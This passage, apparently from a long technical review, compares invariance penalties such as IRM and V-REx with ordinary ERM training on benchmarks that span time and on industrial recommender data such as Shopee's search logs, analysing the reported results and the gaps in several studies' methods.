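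The nine methods in the first version, including ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL, all had the same tuning budget: 20 random combinations of settings for each test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

| Data for choosing the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
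|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the others | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The Coloured MNIST scores average over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures of 17.1% and 66.9%.

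IRM's clear win on Coloured MNIST depends on access to the test environment. When the reversed environment is the test, unused training images have the same colour pattern as the rest of the training data. A model that uses colour is right on 80–90% of them, while a model that uses only shape is right on at most 75%, so the first rule favours settings that leave the model dependent on colour. With two training environments, the second rule leaves only one to train on during tuning.

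The third rule is not a fair benchmark, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge, because it uses data from the test environment, which is supposed to be unknown. Even under this rule, IRM's small overall lead comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. On four datasets, ERM also beat the best published results the researchers had found. They suggest this was due to a larger network, varied alterations of the training images (such as random crops and colour changes), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They add that other methods might also improve with these techniques.

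The datasets probably favoured ERM too. Except in Coloured MNIST, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. This is close to covariate shift, where, in theory, a penalty has little advantage. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of the datasets with the first selection rule. Its scores ranged from 0.8 points below ERM's to 0.5 points above.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

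More recent comparisons mostly match DomainBed's results. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM, 83.5% for CORAL and 85.5% for Fishr. IRM trailed ERM most on sketches, by six points. Fishr's lead suggests that comparing gradients across environments can help where IRM does not.

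*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives on phone sensor data instead of images. None of the alternative objectives significantly beat ERM overall, and several did significantly worse in one of the two test settings. ERM++, a refined version of ERM, came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that was not statistically significant. This is evidence about alternative objectives in general, not about IRM or V-REx in particular.

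Some recent tables reprint results from older experiments. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM. These figures come from a later edition of DomainBed's results, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

PACS also leaves little room for improvement now. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier using features from a large pretrained image model averaged 98.6%. The classifier also received a description of each picture's style, but with the largest models this improved little on ordinary training on the pooled data. Better pretrained features have therefore raised scores on this benchmark much more than the penalties did.

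### Label noise

The benefit of invariance penalties on Coloured MNIST, where some labels are flipped, may not extend to noisy labels in general. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that ERM beat IRM on all five image datasets with 25% label noise. Most of its baseline figures come from an earlier study. ERM scored 74.5% on PACS and 71.9% on VLCS, compared with 71.0% and 70.3% for IRM. On SVIRO, ERM scored 77.9%, while IRM averaged 62.7% with a standard deviation of 14.7 points.

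The difference probably comes from when the labels are flipped. In Coloured MNIST, the researchers choose the colours after flipping the labels, so colour, unlike shape, helps predict even the flipped labels. If someone randomly flips labels in a set of existing photographs, nothing in the pictures indicates which labels are wrong, so the noise makes learning harder without giving the misleading features an advantage.

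Label noise that varies between environments can make V-REx rely more on effects of the label than on its causes, as in the earlier example with one cause and one effect. In one version of Krueger and colleagues' linear simulations where the label's noise varied, V-REx's weights on the effects had a mean squared error of 19.2, compared with 0.1 for IRM. When the noise in the effects varied instead, both methods' errors stayed below 0.01.

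### RMBRec

The clearest positive result on real data comes from RMBRec, the recommender by Cai and colleagues that treats views, cart additions and purchases as environments. They tested it on three shopping datasets by holding out each user's latest purchase and checking whether it was among the model's top ten recommendations. The table shows the share of users for whom it was:

| Dataset | Full model | Without the variance penalty | Relative drop |
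|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 14.6% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| TMall | 15.5% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| Beibei | 9.2% | 8.7% | 5.7% |

Cai and colleagues also tried two gradient-based forms of IRM in place of the V-REx penalty, but V-REx consistently did better. Performance rose with the penalty weight up to a point, then fell.

Another part of the model, which makes a user's representation for views and cart additions resemble their representation for purchases, contributed more than the penalty. Removing it lowered the share by 26–30%. The penalty also did not compensate for a bad environment. On TMall, where only 0.12% of purchases had a matching cart addition, removing cart additions from the data raised the share from 15.5% to 19.0%.

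It is unclear how much of the penalty's benefit comes from invariance. The training objective adds the variance to the loss on purchases alone, so the variance is the only term that depends on how well the model predicts views and cart additions. Removing it therefore also stops the model from training on those behaviours. Replacing the variance with a plain average of the same losses would separate the effect of invariance from the effect of this extra training signal.

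### Conditions behind the successes

In the tests with the largest gains, the misleading feature predicted the training labels better than the stable feature did, so ERM relied on it. In the language experiment, the artificial markers were right only 80% of the time on average, while a model trained without them reached about 90%. ERM therefore relied on them less, and IRM had less to correct.

The relation between the misleading feature and the label also has to differ between the training environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a variant of Coloured MNIST with two colours for each label. One version had four environments, each with a single colour per label. The other had two environments that mixed the colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did not beat ERM in either, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly. If the two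 labels had no colours in common, as the description suggests, colour identified the label equally well in every environment, so the differences between environments would not make IRM reject colour.

Even when both conditions hold, the penalty improves test accuracy only if the misleading relation weakens substantially or reverses after training. Researchers built these datasets knowing that the relation would change in this way. In DomainBed, IRM had a large advantage on Coloured MNIST only when researchers chose the settings using data from the test environment.

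In RMBRec, the penalty improved results when the environments differed naturally and the test contained no reversal. But the model predicted purchases, which were one of its training environments, so the result does not show that the penalty helps in a new environment.

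## How do the penalties fare on datasets that span years?

Several benchmarks train models on earlier years of photographs, news stories or medical records and test them on later years. Nobody controls what changes in these data, and a misleading relation may fade slowly or not at all, whereas in Coloured MNIST researchers chose which relation would reverse and by how much. Two of the benchmarks, Wild-Time and ChronosLex, compare ERM with IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL, but not with V-REx.

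### Wild-Time's datasets and splits

Yao and colleagues assembled Wild-Time in 2022 from five datasets, one of which provides two tasks:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training years | Test years | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | A student's gender, from a school portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 14,901 |
| FMoW-Time | One of 62 land uses, from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 76,863 |
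| MIMIC-IV (readmission) | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| MIMIC-IV (mortality) | Whether a patient dies in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| HuffPost | One of 11 news topics, from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 35,558 |
| arXiv | One of 172 research fields, from a paper's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 1,017,448 |

(The paper gives conflicting dates for the satellite images. Those in the table match its example counts.)

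The networks were small, such as a four-layer image model for the portraits and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for the texts. Current models would probably score higher, so the differences between training methods are more informative than the scores.

The main test splits each dataset at one fixed cut-off date. A second, streaming test updates the model at each time step and measures its accuracy over the next few steps.

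Two of the benchmark's design choices affect how well IRM can do. To set each cut-off, Yao and colleagues tried a range of dates and kept the one with the largest fall in ERM's accuracy from past to future. This shows ERM near its worst and gives other methods a better chance of beating it than a typical date would. But they included only datasets with gradual shifts, leaving out one on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, for example, because performance on it fell suddenly. This disfavours IRM, because its advantage is in theory greatest when a relation collapses or reverses.

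IRM-T, the benchmark's temporal version of IRM, applies the IRMv1 penalty to sliding windows of time. The windows are five years long for the portraits, three for the satellite images, two for the headlines and four for the paper titles. For the hospital records, Yao and colleagues list windows of three time steps, but the training period contains only two steps of three years each, so it is unclear what the environments were.

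Yao and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1 for every dataset and tuned their settings on held-out examples from the training years. As in DomainBed, tuning this way favours models that rely on relations specific to the training data.

### ERM and IRM-T on past and future data

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, or AUC multiplied by 100 for mortality. "Past" scores are for unused examples from the training years. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over three runs.

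| Task | ERM, past | IRM-T, past | ERM, future | IRM-T, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 97.02 | 79.50 (6.23) | 80.46 (3.53) |
| Satellite images | 58.07 | 46.60 | 54.07 (0.25) | 45.00 (1.18) |
| Readmission | 73.00 | 72.33 | 61.33 (3.45) | 56.53 (3.36) |
| Mortality | 90.89 | 89.49 | 72.89 (8.96) | 76.17 (6.32) |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 78.38 | 70.42 (1.15) | 70.21 (1.05) |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 46.30 | 45.94 (0.97) | 35.75 (0.90) |

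IRM-T does better than ERM on future data for Yearbook and mortality, but both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. It does worse than ERM on satellite images and arXiv, by about nine and ten points respectively, which is far more than that variation.

In the worst test year, IRM-T was less accurate than ERM on both datasets, scoring 37.7% against 46.0% on satellite images and 33.9% against 44.1% on arXiv. An invariance penalty that improved accuracy in the worst period might be worth using despite a lower average.

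The Yearbook gain is also weak evidence for invariance because fine-tuning, which trains on each period in turn with no penalty, did even better, at 82.0%. On arXiv, fine-tuning scored 50.3%, more than 14 points above IRM-T.

The results for mortality are more promising. GroupDRO and CORAL, applied to the same kind of windows, also beat ERM on this task, with AUCs of 76.9 and 78.0 against 72.9, while fine-tuning reached only 63.4. The shift was also large, since ERM's AUC on the later years rose to 91.0 when its training data included examples from every period. However, Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study by Guo and colleagues, which used the same hospital database and found that methods of this type were less robust than ERM on several tasks, including mortality.

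For readmission, adding data from every period lowered ERM's accuracy on the later years from 61.3% to 57.2%. The drop from past to future accuracy may therefore reflect harder cases in later years, which an invariance penalty could not fix.

IRM has done better at predicting readmission when the shift is between hospitals. In *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025), it raised the AUC from 51.3, barely better than guessing, to 58.3. This result does not show that IRM handles changes over time.

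### Signs of underfitting

On satellite images and arXiv, IRM-T also scored below ERM on past data, by 11.5 and 7.5 points. This suggests that it underfit, meaning that it failed to learn useful relations in its training data, including some that still held in later years. If IRM-T had dropped only temporary relations, it should have lost accuracy on past data and gained it on future data, as IRMv1 did on Coloured MNIST.

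Memorisation probably doesn't explain the arXiv result. Training took 6,000 steps with batches of 64 titles, for a total of 384,000 titles, or 38% of the training set. When Yao and colleagues repeated the test with a third as much training data, IRM-T's scores barely changed (46.2% on the past and 35.9% on the future).

A small gap between past and future accuracy can make an underfitted model look stable. On satellite images, ERM's accuracy falls by 4.0 points from past to future and IRM-T's by only 1.6, but IRM-T's fall is smaller because its accuracy on past data is so low. On arXiv, even the gap is larger for IRM-T, at 10.6 points compared with 7.8 for ERM.

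A gain on past data and a drop on future data would instead suggest overfitting to the training period. The model would be relying more on relations specific to those years, which the penalty is supposed to prevent. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (Jain and Shenoy, 2024), which proposes weighting examples by age, reprints the Wild-Time results in a table that seems to show this pattern for readmission, with past accuracy of 71.30% for ERM and 72.33% for IRM-T.

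However, the original figure is 73.00%, and Yao and colleagues repeat it in the appendix to the published version. The reprint also lists another method's arXiv scores in the row for mixup, a technique that blends training examples, so 71.30% is probably a copying error too. With the original figure, IRM-T lost accuracy on past data in all six tasks.

The overfitting pattern does appear in the test with less training data, where IRM-T scored higher than ERM on past readmissions (74.4% vs. 70.5%) but lower on future ones (52.0% vs. 55.3%). However, IRM-T's future score had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across three runs, so this is very weak evidence.

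### The effect of sampling

The penalty may not be the only cause of IRM-T's losses. ERM samples uniformly from the whole training set, while IRM-T samples equally from each window, however few examples the window contains.

This can greatly change the mix of years. In the satellite data, 28% of the training images are from 2012, the most recent training year. Only one of the nine possible three-year windows includes 2012, so if IRM-T used all nine, images from that year would make up about 4% of its training examples. Yao and colleagues list only three windows for this dataset, so the actual share may differ.

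The benchmark's version of CORAL samples data in the same way as IRM-T, so its results help separate the effect of sampling from that of the IRMv1 penalty. CORAL scored 49.4% on future satellite images and 42.3% on future arXiv papers. Unless CORAL's own penalty improved these scores, sampling accounts for at most 4.6 of the 9.1 points that IRM-T lost on satellite images, and 3.6 of the 10.2 points it lost on arXiv. The rest would be due to the IRMv1 penalty, even at a weight of 1. Training with the same sampling and no penalty would test this directly.

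### Changing the windows

Yao and colleagues also varied the length and overlap of the windows. These are the resulting accuracies on future data:

| Method | Yearbook | Satellite images | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM-T, original windows | 80.46 | 45.00 | 35.75 |
| IRM-T, two-year windows | 79.47 | 48.50 | not tested |
| IRM-T, windows without overlap | 77.21 | 49.67 | 38.85 |
| ERM | 79.50 | 54.07 | 45.94 |

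On satellite images and arXiv, removing the overlap recovered three to five points for IRM-T, which still scored well below ERM. On the other four tasks, removing it lowered IRM-T's average. The differences on Yearbook are within the variation between runs.

Removing the overlap makes the windows less alike, which should strengthen the penalty, but it also changes how often each year is sampled. If four separate windows covered 2002 to 2012, with only 2011 and 2012 in the last, the share of training images from 2012 would rise from 4% to about 13%. The improvement on satellite images could therefore come from training on more recent images. This explanation is weaker for two-year windows, which would raise the share only to about 5%.

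The sliding-window adaptation did not reliably help IRM. On four of the six tasks, IRM's average was higher without it, although mostly by small amounts. The largest difference was on HuffPost, where IRM scored 71.7% without the adaptation and 70.2% with it. IRM showed no clear improvement on the satellite images, the news data or the hospital data, although Yao and colleagues conclude that the adaptation improves performance.

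### Testing at many cut-off dates

A fixed split can also favour one method by chance. In their streaming test, Yao and colleagues again found that no type of method consistently beat ERM. On most tasks, the invariance methods did slightly better than continual learning, which updates a model while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. However, the invariance methods could store unlimited past data, while A-GEM, a continual-learning method that replays old examples, could store only 1,000 examples.

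Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, ran a newer streaming test on four of the datasets. At each cut-off, they trained ERM on all the data so far. They compared it with IRM, at a penalty weight of 1, and with the latest version of a model that they had fine-tuned on one period after another. The table shows average accuracy over the following years:

| Dataset | Years ahead | ERM | IRM | Latest fine-tuned model |
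|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 10 | 92.10 | 90.24 | 92.64 |
| HuffPost | 3 | 69.37 | 68.31 | 70.59 |
| arXiv | 6 | 42.81 | 39.37 | 47.34 |
| Satellite images | 6 | 32.76 | 30.49 | 32.27 |

IRM scores below ERM on all four datasets, including Yearbook, where it had a small lead in the fixed split. On Yearbook and arXiv, the table lists identical scores and standard deviations for IRM and A-GEM. One method's results may have been copied into the other's row, so these figures need some caution. The HuffPost and satellite figures do not have this problem.

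The latest fine-tuned model beat IRM on every dataset and beat ERM on three. Its lead was largest on arXiv, where the vocabulary of research changes. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase once typical of security papers that later became common in machine learning. A model must learn the new meaning to predict the field of next year's papers, but a penalty that favours relations shared by all past years discourages this.

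### Legal texts

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, tested similar methods on British laws from 1975 to 2018, European Union laws from 1958 to 2015 and cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR) from 2001 to 2019. Each document can have several labels. The laws are labelled by topic, at a coarse and a fine level. For the court cases, task A is to predict which articles of the human rights convention the court found violated, and task B is to predict which violations the applicants alleged.

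The documents changed over time, and the older half of the training data differed more in vocabulary from the test documents than the newer half did. In a fixed split, models trained on the newer half did better on every task than models trained on the older half. Training on both halves was better still, so the older documents remained useful.

The streaming test trains a model on all data up to a given period and tests it on the next period, which is two years for laws and one year for court cases. The baseline is ordinary training on shuffled data. Experience replay instead trains on the periods in order, mixing in stored examples from earlier ones.

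The main measures are two versions of the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model predicts). Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all labels, so common labels affect it most. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Task | Baseline, micro | IRM, micro | Replay, micro | Baseline, macro | IRM, macro | Replay, macro |
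|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 83.89 | 83.48 | 85.91 | 78.97 | 77.83 | 81.51 |
| UK laws, 69 topics | 75.87 | 74.79 | 79.38 | 55.60 | 52.94 | 58.17 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 78.18 | 76.68 | 78.69 | 64.65 | 61.21 | 64.95 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 66.16 | 62.76 | 66.88 | 35.59 | 34.82 | 39.61 |
| ECHR, task A | 69.30 | 76.32 | 70.18 | 51.38 | 48.74 | 51.82 |
| ECHR, task B | 74.86 | 73.42 | 74.91 | 47.22 | 45.82 | 47.46 |

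IRM scores below the baseline in 11 of these 12 comparisons. The exception is micro-F1 on ECHR task A, where it leads the baseline by 7.0 points and replay by 6.1. It also beats the baseline on both ECHR tasks by a third measure, mean R-precision, with gains of 5.8 points on task A and 0.8 on task B. For a document with $R$ correct labels, R-precision is the share of the model's $R$ highest-ranked labels that are correct.

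The result on task A is probably not specific to IRM, since GroupDRO and CORAL also beat the baseline there, with micro-F1 scores of 74.8 and 72.2. Santosh and colleagues overlook this when they write that all three methods underperform the baseline. But macro-F1 fell for all three methods, so they probably improved predictions for common articles and worsened them for rare ones. In the fixed split, IRM's lead on task A was only 1.6 points, and replay matched it.

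It is unclear why task A is different. Task B uses the same court cases, so the texts change in the same way, yet on it IRM has a lower micro-F1 than the baseline. The difference probably comes from the labels or how they relate to the texts.

Replay beat the baseline on all six tasks and all three measures, although some of the gains were tiny. Training on one period after another without replay did worse than the baseline on four tasks, which Santosh and colleagues attribute to overfitting to recent data. Adding old examples removed this disadvantage. Storing those examples was not essential, though, since LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights, did slightly better overall without replay.

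These results are less uniform in the fixed split, where replay fell below the baseline on ECHR task B. Santosh and colleagues suggest that the court documents contain misleading features that persist over the years, so models never unlearn them. Splitting the data into time windows would not help IRM detect such features either.

### Malware

Android malware detection is another candidate for invariant learning, because detectors become less accurate as new variants and families of malware appear. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, attribute this decline to ERM's failure to learn stable features that distinguish malware from harmless apps.

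Their method groups apps into environments by observation date and aligns the model's gradients across them. The diversity of malware families makes good representations hard to learn, so the method also uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar examples in similar ways. Comparing the complete method with ERM would therefore measure the combined effect of both components. Isolating the effect of invariance would require removing the gradient alignment while keeping the contrastive learning and the same training data.

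## What happened on a large commercial data stream?

Wild-Time and ChronosLex cover years of data but are small by commercial standards. Zhu and colleagues ran a much larger test on product search logs from Shopee, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia. They compared incremental ERM with IRM, V-REx and RVP, and all three penalties did clearly worse than ERM. The study first appeared in November 2025 as *A Probabilistic Framework for Temporal Distribution Generalization in Industry-Scale Recommender Systems*. In a revision a year later, they changed the title and called the data "Commercial".

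### The data and the models

The data cover 13 consecutive days in one of Shopee's smaller regions. Zhu and colleagues have released them as *Large-Scale Search Recommendation Dataset for Temporal Distribution Shift*, with about 50 million examples a day and 650 million in all. (The study's figure of about 0.7 billion training examples seems to count all 13 days.)

Each example pairs a user's search request with one item and records whether the user clicked on the item, added it to the cart or bought it. About 14.4% of examples have a click, 1.4% a cart addition and 0.4% a purchase. The examples are grouped into sessions, each with 12 randomly sampled items for the same request.

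Of the 206 features, 101 describe the user and 105 the item. Most item features are numerical, such as click and order counts, and the researchers sorted these into numbered bins. A promotion can easily distort such counts, as with the weekly sales count in the shop example, so the data probably contained the kind of signal that invariance penalties are meant to detect.

In the two-tower model, one network turns the user's features into a vector, another does the same for the item, and the dot product of the two vectors is the score. The training loss combines cross-entropy with ListNet, which compares the items within a list. The networks are identical for ERM and the three penalties, and have about 2.9 million parameters, not counting the tables that store a vector for each feature value.

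Zhu and colleagues trained on the first 11 days, used the 12th for validation and tested on the 13th.

### Test results

| Label and measure | ERM | IRM | V-REx | RVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, AUC | 0.7977 | 0.7775 | 0.7827 | 0.7821 |
| Cart additions, AUC | 0.8494 | 0.8094 | 0.8155 | 0.8134 |
| Purchases, AUC | 0.8920 | 0.8421 | 0.8446 | 0.8419 |
| Clicks, GAUC | 0.7910 | 0.7715 | 0.7764 | 0.7756 |
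| Cart additions, GAUC | 0.7966 | 0.7624 | 0.7708 | 0.7676 |
| Purchases, GAUC | 0.8228 | 0.7831 | 0.7898 | 0.7838 |

The losses in AUC are largest for purchases, the rarest label. ERM ranks 10.8% of the pairs of a purchase and a non-purchase in the wrong order, and IRM ranks 15.8% wrongly, which is 46% more errors. For clicks, IRM makes 10% more errors than ERM.

GAUC is closer to what a shopper would notice. Suppose each group is a session in which one of 12 items was bought. ERM's GAUC of 0.8228 then means that it ranks, on average, about 1.9 of the other 11 items above the purchased one, compared with about 2.4 for IRM.

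These are large differences for this kind of system. Only the invariance penalties were far behind ERM. The five other methods tested, including the one the study proposes, had AUCs within 0.007 of ERM's on every label.

Zhu and colleagues give no error bars for these results, but sampling noise in the test data cannot explain the gaps. A test day with 50 million examples contains about 200,000 purchases. If the examples were independent, the standard error of a purchase AUC would be about 0.0005, a hundredth of the AUC lost with IRM. Examples from the same session are not independent, so the true error is somewhat larger, but still far too small to explain the gaps.

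Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the study doesn't report repeated runs on these data. It does repeat the comparison with a different network, MMoE (multi-gate mixture-of-experts), in which several sub-networks are shared between tasks and each task learns how to weight them. The differences from ERM's AUC were similar:

| Label | Network | IRM | V-REx | RVP |
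|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Original | −0.020 | −0.015 | −0.016 |
| Clicks | MMoE | −0.020 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Cart additions | Original | −0.040 | −0.034 | −0.036 |
| Cart additions | MMoE | −0.041 | −0.034 | −0.035 |
| Purchases | Original | −0.050 | −0.047 | −0.050 |
| Purchases | MMoE | −0.047 | −0.044 | −0.047 |

The same pattern appeared with both networks, so it is unlikely to be the result of an unlucky run. However, both networks used the same 13 days of data and probably the same procedure for the penalties, so the second set of results does not rule out a problem with that procedure.

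### Results day by day

Zhu and colleagues also tested each day's checkpoint on the following day's data. ERM's AUC and GAUC rose as training went on, while the invariance methods got worse.

Harder test days cannot explain the decline, since ERM improved on the same days. Slower learning under the penalties cannot explain it alone either, because a model that learns slowly should still improve with more data.

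The decline is also the opposite of what IRM theory would suggest. If each day was an environment, later checkpoints had more environments to compare, which should have made it easier to rule out spurious features. But the days may have been too alike for that. Zhu and colleagues found that the distribution of categorical features, such as product categories, changed only gradually over time. Gradual change also favours training on the latest data, as incremental ERM does.

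### Undisclosed settings

Zhu and colleagues do not say how they divided the days into environments, how much old data they replayed at each update or what penalty weights they used. They tuned all methods with a grid search, but their appendix gives the search ranges only for their own method. The only detail they give about replay is that the invariance methods made several passes over past periods, which they consider one cause of the failure.

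These omissions make the size of the loss hard to interpret. IRMv1, V-REx and RVP are all the same as ERM when the penalty weight is zero. If the grid had included a weight close to zero and the training had otherwise been the same, the search should have found a model about as good as ERM. The test day came immediately after the validation day, so choosing the wrong weight on the validation day is unlikely to explain a loss of five points.

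That leaves two main possibilities. The grid may have contained only weights that were too large, which is an easy mistake because the suitable weight varies so much between datasets. Or the invariance methods may have trained differently from ERM in some way that hurt their results even without a penalty, such as by replaying old data.

The similarity of the three results favours the second possibility. IRMv1 and V-REx can select opposite predictors, as in the example with a cause and an effect, yet their purchase AUCs differ by only 0.0025. If the penalties caused the harm, the scores would probably differ more. This is not conclusive, because any strong enough penalty can stop a model from learning useful features. A run of ERM on the same replayed data would separate the effect of the penalties from that of the training procedure, but the study does not include one.

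The researchers were also presenting a rival method, so they had less reason to look for the best settings for IRM and V-REx. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* notes that approximations to IRM often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. A loss of five points is more unusual, though, and good tuning should normally prevent it.

### KuaiRand-1K

The penalties did no such harm on the study's second dataset, KuaiRand-1K, which is public data from the video app Kuaishou. Zhu and colleagues chose this version of KuaiRand because some of the others had been filtered in ways that removed changes over time. They split it into ten periods of equal size, trained on the first eight, used the ninth for validation and tested on the tenth. The training set has about 5.3 million examples, less than a hundredth as many as Shopee's.

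The models predicted whether a user would "like" a video, either alone or together with whether the user would follow its creator. These are the AUCs:

| Label | ERM | IRM | V-REx | RVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes alone | 0.9053 ± 0.0029 | 0.9043 ± 0.0019 | 0.9046 ± 0.0013 | 0.9049 ± 0.0022 |
| Likes, with follows | 0.9015 ± 0.0029 | 0.9034 ± 0.0008 | 0.9034 ± 0.0004 | 0.9035 ± 0.0040 |
| Follows, with likes | 0.7816 ± 0.0134 | 0.7816 ± 0.0161 | 0.7779 ± 0.0204 | 0.7783 ± 0.0113 |

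All the differences between methods are within the margins of error. The margins for likes are small enough that a two-point loss, like the one on Shopee's clicks, would have been obvious, but a loss of that size could have gone unnoticed for follows.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast with Shopee to dataset size. They argue that KuaiRand-1K is so small and heavily sampled that the models do not fit it fully, and that the invariance methods therefore do not overfit either.

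The GAUC scores support the first part of this argument. When ERM predicted likes alone, its AUC was 0.91, but its GAUC was only 0.5086 ± 0.0053, barely better than guessing. If the groups are users, the model had mostly learned which people like many videos and had learned almost nothing about which videos each person would like, much as in the example of Ana and Ben. A penalty could hardly make ERM's ranking within groups worse, so the tie on KuaiRand-1K is weak evidence that the penalties are harmless.

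The two tests differ in more than dataset size. Shopee's model had a larger network, more features, different labels and an additional loss for ranking lists. A random 1% of the Shopee training data would contain about 5.5 million examples, almost the same number as KuaiRand-1K. Repeating the comparison on such a sample would show whether dataset size alone accounts for the difference in results.

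### Tests that left out the penalties

Zhu and colleagues also trained models on 40 days of Shopee data from several regions, with about 28 billion training examples. They left out the invariance methods because, they said, resources were limited and models had not fully converged on the 13-day data. We therefore can't tell from this longer run whether models trained with the penalties would have kept getting worse or recovered.

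The penalties were also left out of a two-week trial on live traffic, the test that might have suited them best. During the trial, Shopee held a one-day sale. As on Taobao, users delayed purchases beforehand and then bought heavily on the day. ERM's AUC and GAUC dropped sharply when the sale began and recovered only later in the day, even though the researchers tracked a version updated every hour.

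However, the trial compared ERM only with the researchers' own method. The results for IRM, V-REx and RVP come from a short run of consecutive days. They show that the penalties performed badly in routine daily updating, but not how they would perform during an abrupt change.

### A similar test on film ratings

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the Shopee comparison. In the closest published test, *Reformulating CTR Prediction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied V-REx and GroupDRO to film ratings from MovieLens and Douban. They counted a rating of three or more out of five as a click and treated each half-year as an environment.

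On both datasets, they trained on the first five half-years, tested on a period that began at least two years later, and used the data in between for validation. For Douban, they trained on ratings from January 2012 to June 2014 and tested on ratings from January 2017 to June 2019. The data therefore had far more time to change than in Shopee's next-day tests. The base model was a factorisation machine, which predicts clicks from interactions between pairs of features.

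| Dataset | Training examples | ERM | V-REx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douban | 790,000 | 0.7959 ± 0.0076 | 0.7996 ± 0.0065 | 0.8006 ± 0.0060 |
| MovieLens | 1.7 million | 0.7158 ± 0.0081 | 0.7112 ± 0.0081 | 0.7133 ± 0.0081 |

V-REx's AUC was 0.0037 higher than ERM's on Douban and 0.0046 lower on MovieLens. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations. The standard deviations may be partly due to some test periods being harder for every model, so the differences between methods could be more consistent than they look. The drop on MovieLens was much smaller than the losses seen at Shopee.

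In this test, ERM and V-REx both learned from the same fixed history, whereas at Shopee only the invariance methods reportedly revisited old data. The result therefore suggests that a variance penalty on time windows need not do much harm in itself. It does not show that the penalty would be equally harmless on Shopee's data, because the test used a much simpler model and datasets even smaller than KuaiRand-1K.

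Zhang and colleagues also have their own method to promote, and they explain V-REx's weak results differently. They think stable factors alone cannot predict clicks well enough. During a Covid-19 lockdown, for example, whether an item was in stock affected clicks on some product categories much more than usual.

The paper's own model learns stable and temporary relations separately and includes a variance penalty on the losses. Removing the penalty lowered the AUC from 0.8089 to 0.8075 on Douban and from 0.7171 to 0.7140 on MovieLens. The penalty may therefore help a little when another part of the model accounts for temporary relations, although these differences are also smaller than the standard deviations.

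Other researchers could use the released Shopee data to repeat the original comparison with several random seeds, a full range of penalty weights and an ERM model trained on the same replayed examples. They could also measure which features change their relation to purchases from day to day, but they could not tell whether a promotion caused a change, because Shopee has encrypted the categories and withheld the meanings of the features.

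## Do repeated passes over old data explain the failure?

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results of IRM, V-REx and RVP on Shopee's data. In November 2025 they wrote that the methods miss the factors that are truly stable over time and overfit by making multiple passes over past periods. In the revision a year later, they more cautiously called the results "consistent with" the difficulty of finding such factors and a "tendency to overfit when revisiting past windows".

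The caution is justified, because the study tests neither reason. Missing the stable factors would explain why the penalties failed to help, but not why they did worse than ERM. To do worse, a model must lose something useful that ERM keeps. Repeated passes could cause this loss, but so could a penalty that is too strict.

The study cites two papers as evidence that repeated passes are harmful. Both are about the one-epoch phenomenon, not invariance penalties. In this phenomenon, test performance falls sharply when a second pass over the data begins. The papers are the Alibaba study by Zhang and colleagues and *Taming the One-Epoch Phenomenon* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a remedy.

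### How a penalty multiplies passes

Because V-REx compares losses from a single version of the model, a system that trains day by day must replay earlier examples.

Suppose a system trains on Shopee's 11 training days in sliding three-day windows (days 1–3, then days 2–4, and so on up to days 9–11). It processes nine windows of three days each, so it makes 27 passes over single days of data, whereas incremental ERM makes 11.

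| Days | Passes over each day | Day-passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 to 9 | 3 | 21 |

The model therefore processes about two and a half times as many examples as it would with ERM. From the second window on, two-thirds of the examples in every update are repeats. A system that replayed its whole history each day would process 66 days' worth of data in total, including day 1 eleven times. Zhu and colleagues do not say which schedule they used.

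### What a second pass does to click models

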